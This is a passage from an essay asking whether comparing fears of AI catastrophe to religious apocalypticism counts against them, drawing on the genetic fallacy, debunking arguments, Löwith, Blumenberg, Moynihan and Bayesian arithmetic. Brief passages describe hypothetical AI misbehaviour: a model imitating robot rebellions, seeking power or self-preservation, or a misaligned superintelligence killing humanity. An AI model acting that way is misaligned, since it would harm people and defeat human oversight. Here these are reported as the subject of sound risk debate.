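which is very little. The comparison suits Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. It is too kind to the AI Futures Project, which now calls this likely. Suppose that "likely" means 60 per cent, and that a sceptic says 1 per cent. If it doesn't happen, the result favours the sceptic by

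0.99 / 0.40 = 2.5 to one.

That should move people towards the sceptic's view without settling the matter. Three misses of the same size in a row would favour the sceptic by about 15 to one. The forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down very much, so a year in which governments or companies did so wouldn't count as a miss. A miss also wouldn't show that superintelligence is safe, since the prediction is only about when it will arrive.

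## Does a religious origin or resemblance weaken an argument?

People who compare AI risk to religion usually want the comparison to count against it. Some, like Ruby Thelot in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, rely on the resemblance itself. Others argue that the belief comes from a religious need. In *What Palantir Sees* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Interesting Times*, the Palantir executive Shyam Sankar told the columnist Ross Douthat that secular people in Silicon Valley were using AI to fill a "God-shaped hole in their heart". Even if he is right about why they believe in AI doom, that doesn't show they are wrong about AI.

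### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely by its origin. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Genetic Fallacy* mentions a classic example, in which someone argues that flight is a religious idea, so the Wright brothers must be liars. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists accept the structure because of their experiments, and would wherever he got the idea.

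The philosopher Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief's origin does matter in some cases. If you believe there is a cat on the mat because you saw it in daylight from a few feet away, your belief is probably true, since beliefs formed that way nearly always are. It is harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. If you learn that a friend got a belief from one, you have reason to ignore the friend's opinion but no new reason to believe the opposite. To have that, you would need a source that is wrong more often than chance, such as a teenager determined to disagree with everything their parents believe.

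If somebody fears AI only because of childhood sermons on Revelation, their fear isn't evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe. We would still have to look at AI itself to find out.

A belief's origins matter more when people treat the fact that it is held as evidence that it is true. Klement imagines someone arguing that Christianity must be historically true because that best explains why so many people have believed it. A critic can reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains it better. That reply isn't a fallacy, because the original argument was about what caused the belief.

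People often cite experts' worry as evidence that AI is dangerous. They point to a survey of researchers, a letter signed by employees or Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel prize, and assume that the experts are worried because they have seen good evidence. A critic could answer this argument by showing that religious longing better explains the worry. That would not answer the four-step argument from superintelligence to catastrophe, which doesn't depend on how many people believe it.

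An idea's origin can also be a reason to recheck it. Yudkowsky writes that people who stop believing in the Bible often keep ideas they got from it, and that they should doubt those ideas without assuming the opposite. His advice applies to many of his readers, since most people in the 2016 LessWrong survey had no religious beliefs but came from families that did. The expectation that history will end suddenly is the kind of idea they might have kept. But Yudkowsky adds that when technical arguments exist, they take priority over guesses about people's motives.

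### Debunking arguments

A more careful version of the argument from origins claims only that a belief is unjustified. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments this form:

1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth, roughly, if the beliefs it produces depend on what is true. Tossing a coin to decide what to believe doesn't track the truth, and neither does the affection of a mother who would admire her son whatever he did.

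The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because showing that religion appears somewhere in a believer's past isn't enough. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't discredit relativity. He also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had good reasons to believe. Similarly, a religious upbringing might lead someone to wonder whether the world could end, and they might then investigate and find evidence that it could.

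To debunk the fear of AI, a critic therefore has to show that people would still be afraid even if their stated reasons failed. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out those reasons in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The reasons include the familiar argument about self-preservation and the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want an AI to do. King Midas had this second problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A god grants his wish in the Greek myth, but that doesn't make badly specified goals a religious problem.

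One way to test the first premise is to see what happens when people reject one of the arguments. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei rejects the theory that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He thinks it wrongly assumes they pursue a single narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find they have many humanlike motivations. He still thinks AI could destroy humanity, because some of the strange behaviour that training produces might be destructive. For instance, a model might imitate the robot rebellions in its training data, or decide it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else.

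Amodei thinks catastrophe is a real risk, while people who accept the theory he rejects tend to think it is nearly certain. We would expect this difference if the arguments were influencing what people believe. So a debunker can't just say that people like Amodei will always find another argument for the same conclusion.

Yudkowsky is also a difficult case for the debunker. He set out to build superintelligence before he came to fear it, and if he had believed what he wished to be true, he could have kept his earlier, more pleasant belief.

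The timing doesn't fit a religious explanation very well either. Silicon Valley had lost its faith long before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a need to replace religion can't easily explain why concern grew afterwards. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT attracted interest and money, and that the resulting rush to build AI made people more worried. They find this simpler than some critics' claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI.

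Sankar gives two conflicting explanations for AI doomerism. Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion* reports that he also called it a "fundraising shtick". People who fake a fear to raise money don't feel it, so their doomerism can't come from a longing for God. His best point is about AI itself. He accepts that models get better, but asks why they should suddenly become able to turn us into house cats.

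An essay in The Free Press doubts the God-shaped hole altogether. It argues that people in San Francisco who talk about AI as if it were a god are using shorthand for how powerful they expect it to become. That seems right about some of them, but people are often poor judges of their own motives. According to Religion News Service, talking about the end of the world can reassure religious believers because they feel they are on the side of the one with the power to bring it about. An executive who thinks AI will be safest in his own hands might find the same comfort in its power. That comfort is much less likely to explain the views of people who want nobody to build it.

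A more informative test would be to give believers a strong new objection to one of the four steps and see whether their p(doom) changed. If no such objection ever changed it, the debunker would have a good case. The same test could also show whether sceptics' confidence depends on their arguments.

### Löwith and Blumenberg

German philosophers had a similar dispute about the modern idea of progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that this idea was a secular form of Christian hope. He said that the ancient Greeks had usually thought of history as a cycle, whereas Jews and Christians saw it as a single story leading to salvation, and that modern thinkers had kept this story but left out God.

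Löwith's claim is an example of the secularization thesis, the view that a modern idea is a religious idea in worldly form. VoegelinView's *Modernity and Secularization* quotes a version inspired by the jurist Carl Schmitt, that "all significant concepts of modernity are secularized theological concepts". This is a much stronger claim than that fewer people attend church. If it is true, modern people who say they have left religion behind still depend on religious concepts.

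Hans Blumenberg challenged Löwith at a philosophy conference in 1962 and then in a book, published in English as *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg, 1983). Its first part treats secularization as an accusation of "historical wrong". The word "secularization" once referred to the state taking over church property. Blumenberg thought that anyone who accused modern thinkers of a similar theft should have to prove that the thing taken originally belonged to Christianity and was still the same thing afterwards.

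Blumenberg didn't think progress passed this test. In Christian eschatology, God breaks into history from outside and ends it, whereas progress happens within history, as when astronomers build on earlier astronomers' observations. In one chapter he reverses Löwith's thesis and argues for secularization *by* eschatology. The end of the world kept failing to arrive, so Christians had to make sense of a world that would carry on, and people gradually came to think of history as something they made themselves.

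Blumenberg still had to explain why some theories of progress look so religious. He argued that Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an explanation of what the whole of history was for. When they stopped believing the Christian explanation, they still wanted one, and they stretched the modest idea of progress to provide it. He called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea takes the place of an old one without inheriting its content.

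Scholars still disagree about Löwith and Blumenberg. Detlaf's *Karl Löwith’s secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg’s critique* defends Löwith against the charge of treating religious ideas as a fixed substance that passes from one age to the next. Gordon's *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (2019) aims to build on Blumenberg's work without repeating his errors. We can use both philosophers without settling their dispute, because each suggests a different mistake to look for in beliefs about AI.

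Following Löwith, we can look for conclusions that have lost their support. People who believed that God guaranteed a good end to history had reason to be certain of one. Without God, that certainty needs new grounds. Ray Kurzweil's belief that the Singularity is bound to come may lack such grounds, since he replaces God's plan with evolution, which guarantees nothing. The argument for AI risk is less vulnerable to this objection because none of its steps ever depended on God.

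Blumenberg's theory suggests that fears about AI may have taken the place of the Last Judgment because people still want to know how everything will end. If so, the two resemble each other because they answer the same question, and the fears about AI have to be judged on their own evidence. An argument about AI risk overreaches when it goes from the limited claim that a particular system could be dangerous to the claim that this decade will settle the meaning of the universe.

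### Moynihan's inherited assumption

Thomas Moynihan probably makes the best use of this kind of history in his Noema essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024). He still accepts the distinction he drew in *X-Risk* between apocalypse and extinction, but now thinks that religious expectations can distort how people think about extinction. He wants to find an assumption that people have inherited without noticing, so that they can examine it. He believes the risks are real and does not want to discredit AI safety.

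Moynihan finds Greek roots for the assumption that intelligence tends towards perfection and that nothing recognisably human will survive when it gets there. The Greek words for "perfect", "end" and "die" are closely related. Neoplatonist philosophers taught that a mind becomes perfect by losing everything that makes it an individual, and Christian thinkers applied this idea to history as a whole. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". But the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint, were impatient to reach it. Moynihan calls them the spiritual accelerationists of their time, after the people who now want AI to advance as fast as possible.

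He also finds a precedent for the idea of a misaligned superintelligence. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham emphasised that God could do anything. They distinguished the way God has chosen to act from the far larger range of ways he could have acted, many of them terrifying. In the twentieth century the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted that technology would create a planetary mind, and compared its arrival to a tumour that grows out of humanity and replaces it.

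Moynihan's account has large gaps as a history of influence. Related words are weak evidence of related beliefs, and few AI researchers have read Gregory of Nyssa. But his method doesn't depend on showing who influenced whom, because once he has identified an assumption, anyone can ask whether it is true.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason for believing something like it in 1965. He argued that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving itself, and so on. Whether this leads anywhere near perfection depends on how much each round adds. Suppose that the first round adds 10 units of capability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. However many rounds there are, the total gain can't exceed

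10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20.

If every round of improvement adds 10, the total gain has no limit, and if each round adds more than the last, the gains accelerate. Researchers can investigate which pattern real systems follow. The argument for AI risk doesn't require a perfect AI, since one that levelled off far above human ability would still be a superintelligence.

The same assumption may lie behind Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in their book that a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill us. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Internet of Bugs objects that the AI would have to predict how billions of people would respond, and then how they would respond when their first plan failed. Human society, like the weather, is chaotic in the mathematical sense, so tiny differences at the start grow into huge ones later. If errors in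 a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the air a thousand times more accurately would allow for only about ten more doublings, or 20 more days of useful forecasts.

The newsletter's argument from chaos is a good one against an AI that foresees everything. But we can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. Chaos is therefore a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be certain to defeat us, but a much weaker reason to think it couldn't. The newsletter calls the belief a pseudo-religion, but the argument comes from mathematics and would be just as strong without the label.

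Moynihan thinks optimists make a related mistake when they expect an aligned superintelligence to give final answers to all of humanity's questions. He would prefer to make the world "survivable rather than solved" and leave people free to keep changing their values. He suspects that he went too far in the conclusion of *X-Risk*, where he wrote about intelligence ultimately triumphing over nature.

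### Resemblance as evidence

Resemblance to religion could still be evidence without being proof. Suppose you give some danger a 10 per cent chance of being real, and then learn that people describe it in apocalyptic terms. You think a real danger would attract such talk 60 per cent of the time, and a false one 80 per cent of the time. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new probability as

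(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.78,

or about 7.7 per cent. Other assumptions give other answers.

| Real dangers that attract apocalyptic talk | False dangers that attract it | New probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 14.3% |

The ratio between the first two columns determines whether apocalyptic talk is a reason to worry more or less. The talk is a reason to worry less if false dangers attract it more often than real ones do, and more if the reverse is true.

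A critic can defend the top row by arguing that belief in a false danger needs a gripping story to spread, while belief in a real one can spread because of the evidence. Asbestos and antibiotic resistance are real dangers that seldom remind anyone of Revelation. But neither could end civilisation. It is hard to describe a danger that could, even accurately, without talking about the end of the world, and nuclear weapons did attract such talk. So 30 per cent is probably too low for real dangers of this size.

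According to Palladium, the First World War killed about the same share of the population as the Seven Years' War or the Napoleonic Wars had. It caused far more talk about the end of civilisation, partly because many people had believed that humanity was leaving such wars behind. The talk therefore depended on what people had expected as well as on how bad things were, so neither a lot of it nor a little is a good guide to how much danger there is.

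Even in the top row, the chance of catastrophe is still 3.6 per cent, which is far too high to ignore. Apocalyptic talk would lower a 10 per cent chance to one in a thousand only if false dangers were about 111 times as likely as real ones to attract it. Since false dangers can't attract it more than 100 per cent of the time, real dangers would have to attract it less than 1 per cent of the time, which is very hard to believe.

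It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If you arrived at 10 per cent by considering how many prophecies of doom have failed, you have already allowed for much of the resemblance between those prophecies and warnings about AI. Someone who has studied the arguments about AI should learn less from the way people talk about it, because they can judge the arguments directly.

### A label that fits every side

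Religious language is also easy to apply to other sides of the debate. Some accelerationists believe that economic and physical forces are bringing about superintelligence whatever humans want, which sounds like destiny. Sceptics who expect society to adapt to AI as it adapted to electricity could be accused of trusting in providence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, argued that AI needs no new laws because market forces already discourage companies from releasing unsafe products. The Blaze's *The backlash to AI doomerism is rediscovering an old spiritual truth* (2026) approvingly detected "more than a whiff of spirituality" in this argument.

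People who worry about AI also accuse one another of religious thinking. Amodei warns against thinking about the risks in a "quasi-religious way", and considers prophecies of salvation just as unhelpful as prophecies of doom. Yet he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that will test our spirit and our soul. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei tries to look like the sensible middle ground while putting down anyone who speaks too plainly. Amodei has a point about language that puts people off, but how a warning sounds has little to do with whether it is correct.

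If the label "religious" fits believers in AI risk and sceptics equally well, we can't use it to decide which of them is right. Kahane notes that the same is true of debunking arguments, because each side's beliefs may have an unflattering explanation. If both explanations were correct, neither side would be justified and we wouldn't know whether AI is dangerous, which isn't reassuring when everyone could die.

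A critic could correctly reply that some beliefs resemble religion more than others. But if resemblance counts against a forecast, it counts more heavily against the hope that superintelligence will bring abundance and immortality than against the fear of extinction. By Norman Cohn's definition, the hope is much closer to millenarianism.

### Worldviews and checks on reasoning

The comparison is more useful as a warning about how groups reason. Sigal Samuel makes a version of this point about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She trained in philosophy and can usually compare two arguments, but the book and its critics reminded her of the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. She found each side convincing while she was reading it, but couldn't hold both in mind together.

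She concluded that she was comparing worldviews. A worldview, in her sense, combines basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. These support one another so well that a reader may not notice if one is faulty. She recommends examining each piece of the story separately. *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, a Vox newsletter, adds that she ends up preferring a third view to both.

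Her title is unfair, because a worldview can contain arguments, and she finds many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling". People who regard AI as an ordinary technology have a worldview too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes their best-known essay, which describes its goal as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", although the essay also defends several propositions.

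Her remedy works well, though. Yudkowsky told her that our species can colonise the galaxies only by betting on superintelligence. Many people don't care about colonising galaxies, and may suspect that the whole case rests on a value they reject. They can check by removing that value and seeing what is left. The claim that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone and the wish not to die are both unaffected, but the case for ever building a superintelligence becomes weaker.

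Close communities, religious or not, can distort their members' reasoning, for example through loyalty. People who would lose their friends and jobs if they changed their minds about AI will probably be slow to do so, which makes anonymous surveys and the views of people who have left worth having. Sceptics at AI companies have the same problem if they would lose their shares by admitting to doubts.

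Deference is harder to notice, and it can make a belief seem much better supported than it is. Suppose that each of ten researchers is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. If all ten are worried and reached that view independently, their agreement favours the danger by

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to one.

If nine of them trusted the tenth, it favours the danger by only two to one. Real communities are somewhere in between, and the number of names on a letter doesn't show where. It helps to ask people which arguments they have checked for themselves.

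Motivated reasoning is the tendency to accept weaker arguments for conclusions we want than for ones we don't. People can guard against it by saying beforehand what evidence would change their minds. Amodei accepts that a search for signs of danger must be able to show that there is none. People who expect AI to be safe should be equally willing to say what would worry them.

### "Religious" and "false"

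Religious believers have a simpler objection to the comparison, that "religious" doesn't mean "false". A debunking argument assumes that religion fails to track the truth, and they reject that premise. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, whom Kahane discusses, placed special trust in the beliefs people form naturally, which is reasonable if God designed the human mind. A Christian who thinks God revealed the Last Judgment won't think that resembling it discredits another forecast.

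Some of the critics are believers themselves. The Blaze describes AI doomerism as an inverted religion, but it objects to the attempt to build an evil god and has nothing against faith. Sankar told Douthat that religious people are the most sceptical of AI doom. These critics object that technologists have put a machine in God's place. A secular critic who makes the same comparison can't rely on that objection and needs a separate reason to think the forecast is wrong.

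An atheist doesn't have to dismiss every warning with a religious origin. The Moken, a seafaring people off the coast of Thailand and Myanmar, have a legend about a wave that angry spirits send to eat people. When the sea drew back in December 2004, Moken villagers who knew the legend ran for high ground and survived the tsunami. Even if the spirits don't exist, the legend presumably preserved the memory of earlier waves.
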